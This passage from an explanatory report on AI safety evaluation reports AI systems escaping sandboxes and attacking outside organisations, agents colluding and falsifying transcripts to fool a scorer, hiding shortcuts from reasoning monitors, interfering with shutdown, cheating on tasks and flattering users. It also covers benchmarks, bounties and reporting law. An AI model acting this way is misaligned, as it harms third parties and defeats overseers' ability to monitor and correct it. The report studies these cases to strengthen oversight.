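Tests of the missing kind appeared around the time of that count. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) covers 40 benchmarks from April 2023 to March 2026 that examine how agents behave when they have tools or an environment to act in. The six that focus on autonomy and control all date from 2025 or 2026. RepliBench has 86 tasks that test the skills a model would need to copy itself, such as extracting its own *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) and setting up computers to run them. SHADE-Arena gives an agent an ordinary job and a hidden harmful goal, and measures whether it can pursue the harmful goal while appearing harmless to a monitor. Another benchmark tested whether 13 models would interfere with a shutdown, and Grok 4 did so in 97% of trials.

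The 2025 count found no questions on self-replication or evasion of oversight, but both now have public tests, as does collusion between AI systems. Li and colleagues left out benchmarks that measure only capability, so their review doesn't show whether public tests of AI research have also caught up.

The empty category in their matrix is *robustness*, meaning whether an agent behaves the same way when somebody rewords a request, or whether one early mistake spreads through a long task. None of the 40 benchmarks takes it as a main subject, though seven touch on it. Many people would call such failures ordinary bugs. Exam-style benchmarks favour mundane harms and neglect catastrophic ones, but that pattern doesn't hold for agent benchmarks, which include a dedicated test for self-replication but none for inconsistency.

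More benchmarks test attacks than test a model's own conduct. In 17 of the 40, the danger comes from a user who asks for something harmful or from trouble planted in the agent's surroundings, usually by an attacker. Only six directly test the agent's own tendencies. A tester who thinks of the danger as misuse will naturally write the first kind of test, but attacks are also much easier to script than behaviour nobody asked for. Results on an agent's own tendencies can also depend on small details. In one benchmark of *scheming*, where a model covertly pursues goals its users didn't give it, removing a single tool cut the rate from 59% to 3%.

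Li and colleagues also ran twelve models through four of the benchmarks to see whether the benchmarks ranked them alike. The rankings agreed no better than chance, with a Kendall's $W$ of 0.10 (1 means all the rankings match, and values close to 0 mean they are unrelated). AgentHarm measures whether an agent carries out harmful tasks that its user requests. GPT-5.4 was among the safest models there, with an unsafe score of 0.04, and Grok 4.20 was the worst at 0.74. AgentDojo measures whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the emails and documents it handles. Attacks on GPT-5.4 always succeeded, while Grok 4.20 had the best result of the twelve, with attacks succeeding 40% of the time.

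The figure of 0.10 somewhat overstates the disagreement, because ten of the twelve models scored exactly zero on one of the four benchmarks, which therefore barely separated them. The reversal between AgentHarm and AgentDojo doesn't depend on that benchmark, and is a clear example of a label affecting evidence. A company that takes "misuse" to mean bad requests from users would test GPT-5.4 with something like AgentHarm and report that it is very safe, but the same company would report that it is very unsafe if it worried about outsiders hijacking its customers' agents.

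By September 2026, there were enough public tests to score models separately on loss of control. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks under the four EU risks and ran them on 18 models. On loss of control, where a higher score is safer, companies' scores ranged from 25.2 for Mistral to 75.4 for Anthropic. Emmerson and colleagues say that coverage is still uneven across the risks. They also rewrote each item in several ways, and scores fell by 14 to 37 points when they counted only a model's worst answer to each item. The worst answer is arguably the right one to count for catastrophic risk, since a single failure may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

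### Counting failures without weighing them

A benchmark can cover the right harm and still provide little information about catastrophe because of how it records that harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only known risks with triggers chosen in advance. Another 33 search for new versions of risks that researchers already partly understand, and two look for unforeseen dangers. This matches the earlier criticism that safety frameworks are built on fixed lists.

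In 166 of the benchmarks, the main or only result is a pass or fail rate. By that measure, a model that insults one user in a hundred would get the same score as one that gives one user in a hundred a working recipe for nerve gas. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish between degrees of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the degrees they use.

Yu and colleagues propose a first correction, which is to weight each failure rate by how often people actually make that kind of request:

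$$f = (1 - r)\,p$$

Here $r$ is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, $p$ is the share of real conversations that contain such a request, and $f$ is an estimate of how often the model complies in practice. They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, which refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. Sexual content came up in 5.93% of real conversations and self-harm in 0.05%, so $f$ is about 0.9% for sexual content and 0.001% for self-harm, a difference of roughly 800 times even though the refusal rates look fairly similar.

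(Two of the four results that Yu and colleagues print don't follow from their own inputs. They give 0.12% for sexual content and 1.15% for violence and extremism, where the formula gives about 0.90% and 0.15%. Their general point survives the correction.)

For catastrophic risk, this correction could make matters worse if used alone. Hardly anybody asks a chatbot how to culture a dangerous pathogen, so $p$ is tiny and the estimate is close to zero however badly the model behaves. The estimate also has to account for how much damage one success would do. Yu and colleagues recommend combining likelihood with severity, but most existing benchmarks don't include severity figures.

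### The price of a fault

OpenAI's bounties show more directly how a label can determine whether a researcher gets paid. Its first scheme, launched in 2023 with the announcement *Bug Bounty Program*, offered $200 to $20,000 for security flaws. OpenAI excluded safety problems with the model itself, saying these were not "individual, discrete bugs" that engineers could fix directly. A researcher who got ChatGPT to give dangerous advice could report it through another channel but would not be paid.

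A similar distinction affects the public catalogue of software flaws, in which each entry has a CVE ("common vulnerabilities and exposures") number. OpenAI can assign these numbers for its own products, but its policy excludes hallucinations, policy bypasses and *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards (OpenAI, 2025). Under this policy, security teams won't find any of these in the catalogue. They will also miss many ordinary bugs, because OpenAI generally doesn't assign numbers to flaws on its own servers, where ChatGPT runs.

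In March 2026, OpenAI began to pay for reports of some safety problems, mainly model behaviour that resembles a software bug. Its Safety Bug Bounty covers issues that pose real risks "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability" (OpenAI, 2026). These include harmful actions by agents and attacks in which hidden text hijacks a user's agent, though a hijacking attack qualifies only if it works at least half the time. Jailbreaks remain outside the public programme. A flaw that fits none of the listed categories may earn a reward if it has "actionable, discrete remediation steps", and OpenAI had also used the word "discrete" in 2023.

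Two teams sort the reports and may pass them to each other "depending on scope and ownership". The company's own procedure therefore uses a report's label to decide which team owns it.

| OpenAI programme | What earns the top reward | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| Security, November 2026 | An exceptional critical flaw | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses |
| Security, November 2026 | Other critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT | $30,000 before bonuses |
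| Biology, July 2026 | A universal jailbreak of the biology safeguards | $50,000 |
| Safety, March 2026 | A severe, consistently reproducible fault, with suggested remedies | $7,500 |

OpenAI's top payout for a security flaw is about 23 times its top payout for a safety fault. The safety figure comes from SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, and the November payouts come from Pogorelec's (2026) *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*.

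These prices depend partly on who else is buying and how hard each flaw is to find, so they don't rank how much OpenAI cares about each harm. Criminals and governments also buy security flaws, so the company has to outbid them or at least pay enough that people who find flaws can afford to report them. There is probably a much smaller market for ways to make an agent misbehave. Almost anyone can get a chatbot to be rude, and OpenAI would get far too many reports if it paid for each one, which may be why it excludes jailbreaks that produce only rude language. A serious security flaw takes skill to find and may expose a very large number of customers at once.

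The programmes' ages are another likely factor. OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* announced an increase in the maximum security reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in 2025, about two years after the security programme launched. The safety programme is still in its first year.

The biology reward is the best evidence that a problem's label doesn't determine how much a company pays for finding it. A universal jailbreak is hardly a discrete bug, and the 2023 rules excluded problems of this kind. Yet OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward for one from $25,000 to $50,000, more than the base reward for an ordinary critical flaw in ChatGPT. Selected researchers work under a non-disclosure agreement and have to beat a challenge that OpenAI has set in advance. So when a company takes a catastrophic misuse risk seriously, it can turn a diffuse problem into a challenge with clear criteria for success.

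None of these programmes offers a comparable prize for misalignment. Someone who found that an agent quietly undermined the people overseeing it could report this to the safety programme, which accepts reports of harmful actions by agents if the harm is plausible and material. But its top reward is $7,500, for faults that appear consistently, and tendencies often don't. Suppose an agent destroys something valuable in one run out of 200. An outside researcher might run it a hundred times and see nothing, while customers who ran it a million times would suffer about 5,000 losses.

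In the clinic example, the missing confirmation prompt would make an excellent bounty report because it has one cause, one demonstration and one repair. Pogorelec reports that OpenAI pays extra for high-quality reports because a reliable demonstration helps engineers isolate the bug and develop a fix. The model's tendency to put the task above the user's obvious wish is more worrying, but it would make a poor report unless it showed up nearly every time. Bounties are probably the wrong tool for finding that kind of problem. A company needs many controlled runs instead, which use computing power and staff time rather than prize money.

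### A model that flattered its users

Some harms fit none of the categories. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly *sycophantic*. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained the episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

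The update had looked good in automated evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI based its decision on the evaluation results and the users' reaction. None of the evaluations it used to decide whether a model was ready for release tested for sycophancy.

OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it concluded that the update's changes had together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Neither "misuse" nor "bug" describes this well, because no malicious person was involved and no single line of code had failed. The trial with users was particularly bad at detecting the problem because people tend to like agreement, so sycophancy itself raised the score.

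OpenAI's staff, however, did have a name for the harm. They had discussed sycophancy for some time, and the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. But no rule required anyone to measure sycophancy before a launch. Staff knew about the problem, but their knowledge didn't lead to a test, and a better vocabulary wouldn't have changed that.

Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and said it would treat such behavioural problems as reasons to block a launch. GPT-5's system card, the report published with the model to describe its tests, included sycophancy scores that August. Anthropic likewise added tests after its models broke into outside systems in 2026. In both cases the company wrote the test after the harm had reached the public. That is tolerable with sycophancy, because a company can withdraw a flattering model in days, but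 it is a bad way to learn which catastrophes the tests should have covered.

### When a repair hides the fault

A company that treats misbehaviour as a bug will try to remove it and then check that it has gone. The check can mislead if the fix removes only the evidence of the misbehaviour. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google describes a training run in which this happened by accident.

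Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble, such as a plan to take a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. In one training run, Google mistakenly applied its penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning as well. The model's mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

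Tracking only the open mentions would have made the result look like a great success. Training rewards whatever lowers the penalty, and a model can lower it either by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less. The figures indicate that writing about them less accounted for at least part of the fall. Google noticed because it also measured unmentioned shortcuts, and it cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

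Repairing an ordinary software bug, such as the one in the clinic's confirmation prompt, rarely makes the fault harder to detect. But training a model to stop showing a symptom can leave the underlying tendency in place. Repeating the same test after a fix is therefore weaker evidence for a model than for ordinary software. The second test needs to look for the behaviour in a way that the training didn't target.

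### Checking misalignment from outside

Outside evaluators have begun to examine whether companies' evidence on misalignment is good enough. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to align the models.

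Despite this agreement, METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If the risk is low mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, each stronger model will need new evidence that its risk is low, and METR doubts that the current methods can provide it.

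Anthropic is unlikely to have avoided the subject by choosing a milder word, since the section that METR reviewed has the alarming term "misalignment" in its title. The company also assigned people to the problem and published its case. The weakness is in the quality of the tests, and much of it is probably technical, given the evaluation gap that Bengio and colleagues describe.

Simpler kinds of misaligned behaviour are easier to count. In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, whose measures include how often agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

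Cheating on a task is far from catastrophic, and a low cheating rate in 25 scenarios doesn't show that a model would behave well with control of something important. As a measure of loss of control, the tracker shares some of the weakness of xAI's honesty threshold. But Gray Swan chose the scenarios itself, so no developer could leave cheating out or decide what to call it. The tracker also shows differences between models that a company-wide framework would miss. Google publishes one set of rules for its frontier models, but the cheating rates of two of its models differ by a factor of almost eight.

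## What changed when Anthropic revised its explanation of the same incidents?

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic twice explained how its Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during tests. On July 30 it mainly blamed the test set-up. On September 9 it concluded that the models' own behaviour had been misaligned. Both explanations cover the same break-ins, so comparing them could help show whether describing a problem differently changes what a company measures. The comparison isn't clean, though, because Anthropic learned a lot in the six weeks between them.

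The break-ins happened during *capture-the-flag* exercises, which measure hacking ability. The tester invents a target, hides a piece of information (the "flag") on it, and asks the model to break in and find it. Irregular, an outside firm, built these exercises. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic ran the models without the cyber safeguards used in its public products. This is normal in such tests because testers want to know what the model itself can do.

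### The July explanation

Anthropic started looking for incidents on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. It reviewed 141,006 test runs, found three incidents by the next day and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) within a week. It found a fourth incident in August.

| Model | What it did | Anthropic in July | Anthropic in September |
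|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target and took user data | It saw that the company was real but carried on | It hardly ever asked whether it had permission |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software repository, then entered a security company's database | It believed that the internet was a simulation | It explained away strong evidence that the internet was real |
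| Internal research model | Broke into an outside organisation's systems after its assigned target went offline | It stopped once it saw that the target was real | It usually carried on when researchers replayed that moment |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside system after its task became impossible | (not yet found) | It tried to give up eight times, but the command to quit didn't work |

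Anthropic called the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", though it added that the line between the two isn't perfectly sharp. A *harness* is the software that runs a test. The phrase comes from a list of ways Anthropic's incidents differed from OpenAI's, so it also set the company apart from a rival whose models had exploited an unknown flaw to get out.

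Most of the remedies followed from that diagnosis. Anthropic promised to secure its test environments, monitor test transcripts continuously, improve its tools for investigating them and check its vendors more rigorously. These measures would help Anthropic check whether a test environment is sealed and monitored, but would help much less in explaining why a model that got out went on to attack a stranger.

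But Anthropic also criticised the models in the July post. It reported that Opus 4.7 had kept attacking a system after recognising that it was real, and said the lengths to which Mythos 5 went "fall short of ideal behavior" whatever the model believed. Anthropic promised more training on this and said it was talking to METR about an outside review with access to all the transcripts.

### Six weeks of new evidence

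On August 4 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported a separate incident that a configuration mistake couldn't explain, because the institute had deliberately switched on internet access. UK AISI had run one hacking challenge 122 times across several models. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

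In mid-August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", mainly because of the British incident. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company hadn't yet read the institute's transcripts when it raised the rating, and it thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low".

Members of the US House of Representatives also wrote to Anthropic on August 10 about its possible negligence. A second letter, which the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) published on September 2, said that the company's answers were insufficient and that it had neither released the logs nor addressed a question about how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised containers in the past year.

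By then Anthropic had moved away from its July position. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Most of the post was still about containment. Anthropic had paused some tests, built a classifier that blocks escape attempts as they happen, and written rules for outside testers. One rule is to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment, which may be false.

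Anthropic found the fourth incident in August, when staff assembling transcripts for METR noticed that the July search had missed a batch with internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

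The missed batch prompted this much larger search, not the "misalignment" label. The first scan also looked for web addresses and similar signs that a model had reached the internet, so it could easily have overlooked a model that behaved just as recklessly inside a properly sealed test.

### Checking what the models said they believed

In July, Anthropic inferred what the models believed mostly from their written reasoning. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic took this at face value. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdraws that inference and attributes it partly to the rush to disclose the incidents.

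The researchers first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence. They showed fresh copies of the model each piece of output it had received during the incident, one at a time and without the history, and asked whether it came from a real or simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be real. In the original run, the model's reasoning had clearly treated incoming evidence as real only three times, or in about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise the evidence, but interpreted it differently during the task.

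The researchers also cut the transcript off at a chosen point, inserted a question and recorded the model's answer. Shortly after Mythos 5 settled on its plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. By the time it published the malicious package, almost none did, although it had seen much more evidence. When the researchers described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read, the share admitting possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. That suggests the model's stated confidence was biased, but answers that depend on the question's wording are also an unreliable measure of belief.

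The strongest evidence against the July account came from *resampling*, in which researchers restart the model from some point in the transcript, change what it sees, and let it continue many times. They restarted Mythos 5 from just before it committed to publishing the package and added signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test in about 45% of runs either way. If a mistaken belief had been the main cause of the attack, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common.

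When the researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 no longer published the package by its original route in any run, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it. It seems to have treated any doubt about whether the host was live as permission to continue.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, had already written that the company was real, so further proof hardly changed its behaviour. It engaged with the company's system in 69% of unmodified reruns and 67% of those with the extra proof. A banner saying that access wasn't permitted cut this to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model read from the system without changing anything. A firm note from the operator cut it to zero. This partly supports the July diagnosis, because a prompt that clearly set out which systems were off limits might well have prevented the attack.

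The same remedy looks weaker for Mythos 5. A reminder of the permitted targets stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% after it had taken three more turns. Its original run lasted nearly 1,900 actions.

The most reassuring part of the July post concerned the internal research model, the newest of the three, which had stopped by itself. Anthropic cautiously read this as a sign that more advanced models might behave better. But when researchers replayed the moment at which the model stopped, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. Anthropic doesn't know whether it would have stopped later in the others. In another experiment, researchers gave the model a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty. In every run, it used the command within four turns of discovering that its target had gone offline. A better-designed test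 would probably have avoided the harm in this case too.

Finally, Anthropic examined the models' internal activity with tools that translate it into words. Mythos 5 took 234 actions while explicitly describing its surroundings as simulated, and in 44 of those the tools detected a signal that the surroundings were real. The tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic calls the results inconclusive on their own. The case for misalignment doesn't depend on them, because the resampling results are based on what the model did.

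### The tests Anthropic added

Anthropic then built simulated versions of the incidents, in which an automated auditor plays out a scenario with the model. Three scenarios are now a standard part of its testing before release.

| Scenario | What counts as a failure | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hacking exercise whose only solution lies outside the permitted targets | A severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or entering an outsider's system | 82% | 31% | 33% | 22% |
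| A coding or data job that the model can't finish inside its *sandbox*, the sealed environment it works in | An attempt to cross the boundary | 59% | 15% | 0% | 48% |
| A simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face | An attack on the simulated company | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic presents Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 as improvements on Mythos 5, and they are. But in the hacking exercise they did no better than Opus 4.7, an older model that had attacked a real company, or than Opus 4.6, at 21%. It looks more as though Mythos 5 was unusually bad than as though models are steadily improving on this test. The sandbox results show a clearer improvement in the newest models. (Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but its own chart has Sonnet 4.6 higher, at 70%.)

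None of these percentages estimates how often a model would do harm in ordinary use, because the auditor actively tries to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often real users set impossible tasks with unclear limits. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. A 31% failure rate could therefore mean that Opus 5 is reckless, or that it recognised the test and behaved as one might in a game, and better scenarios may not resolve this ambiguity.

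The same question came up again in October, when Anthropic and the British institute published separate analyses of the institute's incident. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. They agreed to call the problem misalignment but had not settled how to measure it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested.

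### What an operational review would have missed

The alignment inquiry also revealed a decision that an inspection of network settings would never have found. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with and one without tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible jobs that rewarded only accepting failure. The version trained without these tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and staff found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it, and now calls removing the tasks a mistake.

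This resembles the Uber crash, where the important question was why engineers had switched off the brake. Anthropic made the trade because it had weak evidence that the extra training made the model lazy. It later scored Mythos 5 and a version trained on more tasks of this kind for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. The median was 4 for Mythos 5 and 2 for the other version. Anthropic still hasn't found a single root cause, so the training decision is probably only part of the explanation.

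The inquiry also exposed a weakness in additional monitoring, one of the remedies Anthropic had promised in July. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it had treated the model's written claim that everything was simulated as true. It flagged about half when the written reasoning was removed. A separate monitor that Anthropic built after the incidents catches this behaviour reliably. A company that regarded the incidents as a containment problem would have had little reason to check whether a model's reasoning could mislead its monitors.

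### Did the new name produce the new tests?

The timing suggests that the revised explanation may have changed what Anthropic measured. While Anthropic was calling the incidents operational, it mostly promised to check environments and vendors. After it called them misalignment, it published tests of the models' conduct and made those tests routine. A company that stopped at the first explanation could have carried out every containment measure on its list and considered the matter resolved. That explanation would have been accurate but incomplete, since Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

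Most of the evidence, however, suggests that Anthropic changed the label because of what it measured. It was discussing an outside review and promising more training while it still used the milder label. The British incident then showed that the configuration mistake couldn't explain every case, and the resampling experiments showed that false beliefs couldn't explain what Mythos 5 did. Pressure from Congress may also have contributed, although the letters didn't require Anthropic to use the word "misalignment". Much of the original wording was probably due to haste, since the company had spent only a week on its review before publishing.

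The vocabulary wasn't new to Anthropic either. It had described milder forms of both behaviours in earlier system cards, including a case in which a model justified price-fixing in a business simulation. But it hadn't been tracking biased reasoning closely or measuring it from one training run to the next. OpenAI had likewise named sycophancy as a problem before it had a routine test for it.

### METR's investigation

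Anthropic did nearly all of this analysis itself. In September the company announced an agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview staff, who had permission to share confidential information. By early December METR had published no findings from the investigation.

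Two other METR reports on Anthropic came out in the meantime, but neither can replace it. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the company's risk report using only the report itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI speeds up the company's research. It does give some idea of what publication may involve, because METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

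The Decoder reports that METR has argued an investigation of this kind should establish which models misbehaved, under what conditions and with which safeguards running. Anthropic has answered much of this itself, and it released the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check its reading of the worst incident. It has published only excerpts from the other three, so outsiders can't yet check its account of those in the same way.

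## Which AI incidents must be reported to a government?

Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily disclosed their models' break-ins. Three American states have passed reporting laws for the most advanced AI models, but these laws generally require a company to tell officials only after a model has contributed to death, injury or enormous damage. The 2026 break-ins had no known effects of that kind.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

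California's law, SB 53, came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. It applies to companies that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, and requires them to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). An analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), lists four kinds:

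1. Somebody accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit the deception, and only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

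SB 53 is one of the laws that set the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

So if a spy copied the weights of even the most dangerous model, the developer would not have to report it until somebody was hurt. The law would cover the agent's deletion of the clinic's records only if a patient was harmed and somebody classed it as a loss of control.

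A developer has 15 days to report after discovering an incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 24-hour rule applies only to events that belong to one of the four kinds, so it does not cover near misses that fall outside them. The report is short and includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief plain description, and whether the event involved the company's internal use of a model.

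New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition of a reportable incident (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (The Next Web, 2026) describes the two laws as stronger than California's, but neither requires companies to report events outside that definition.

The requirement of actual harm was partly a late change. The committee's analysis lists it among amendments that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Others cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and dropped independent audits. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* reports that OpenAI and business groups opposed the bill, and that a co-sponsor said the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments. None of this shows who wanted the harm requirement.

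Mission Local reports that in 2024 eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind SB 1047, an earlier and tougher bill, were "hypothetical", and that some technology executives called them science fiction. Newsom vetoed the bill. A legislator who considers a danger hypothetical may well want to hear about it only after it has hurt someone, though one who wanted to spare companies paperwork might draft the same clause.

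The definition also affects which whistleblowers the law protects. SB 53 covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* objects that this leaves out most people who work for AI companies.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI started experiments with ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether agents can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, built on GPT-5.6 Sol and other models, including an unreleased one. It had switched off the safety filters that normally block hacking and placed each agent in its own sandbox. The fullest public account of what followed is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026),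 produced with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

Some ExploitGym tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of other agents in the service they used to install software, and one agent used that service to set up a message board. About 1,200 agents eventually joined and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

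Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags they were supposed to capture. But they expected the scoring program to check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. As METR understands it, OpenAI never turned on such a check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed. Instead, hundreds of them worked on ways to fool the scoring program, and by July 11 about 700 were attacking Hugging Face.

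Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's tests. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI said on July 21 that the agents were its own.

According to early accounts, including Arnold and Llerena's, the agents were trying to get the benchmark's answers. METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. A short report filed in July would probably have been wrong about the agents' goal, even if the company had been honest.

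### Did the attack meet the definition?

Nobody died or was injured, and the financial damage was far below $1 billion, so the first three kinds of incident don't apply. Arnold and Llerena examined the fourth kind element by element.

*Deception.* In July they thought this element was arguable. The agents had bypassed their restrictions, but one could also say that they had used every available means to finish the job, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide it. METR has since reported evidence that they did. Agents extensively researched how to falsify their own transcripts, and some made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small.

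With METR's evidence, the attack more likely than not meets this element. OpenAI could still argue that the agents were trying to fool a scoring program, and that a scorer isn't part of a developer's "controls or monitoring", but this distinction is weak because a developer also relies on transcripts to see what its agents have done.

The deceptive behaviour must also occur outside a test designed to elicit it. The attack happened during an evaluation, but that evaluation, ExploitGym, was designed to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore reads the exclusion too broadly when it says the law expressly excludes the attack. Arnold and Llerena think the attack arguably meets this element too.

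*Materially increased catastrophic risk* is the hardest element to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena reason that nearly every improvement in a model's abilities raises the damage it might do, and that a breach with no injuries and limited losses is far less severe than mass death. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the attack was an example of both. Because the attack was small, lawyers could dispute how much it demonstrates about the risk of a catastrophe.

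California's officials took the narrower view. At a hearing on August 10, more than two weeks before METR published its findings about falsified transcripts, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the event "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The agency later told Mission Local that the law wasn't meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. That is reasonable, since an AI company shouldn't have to report a stolen laptop to the emergency services. But it hardly settles whether a company should have to report that hundreds of agents escaped its tests and attacked a third party.

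Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

A company also has to decide whether an event qualifies before it knows much about it. OpenAI knew by July 21 that its agents were responsible, so a 15-day deadline would have run out by August 5. At that point METR's researchers were beginning the second of three visits, and they published the evidence of deception on August 26. The law lets a company amend a report, but a company that sees no clear deception in the first two weeks may never file one.

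This law's definition of a reportable incident includes deception but doesn't mention "misalignment" or "bug". When Anthropic changed its account of its own incidents from an operational failure to misalignment, that change alone did not make them reportable. They might have been reportable if Anthropic had found that a model deceived its staff.

### What OpenAI let outsiders investigate

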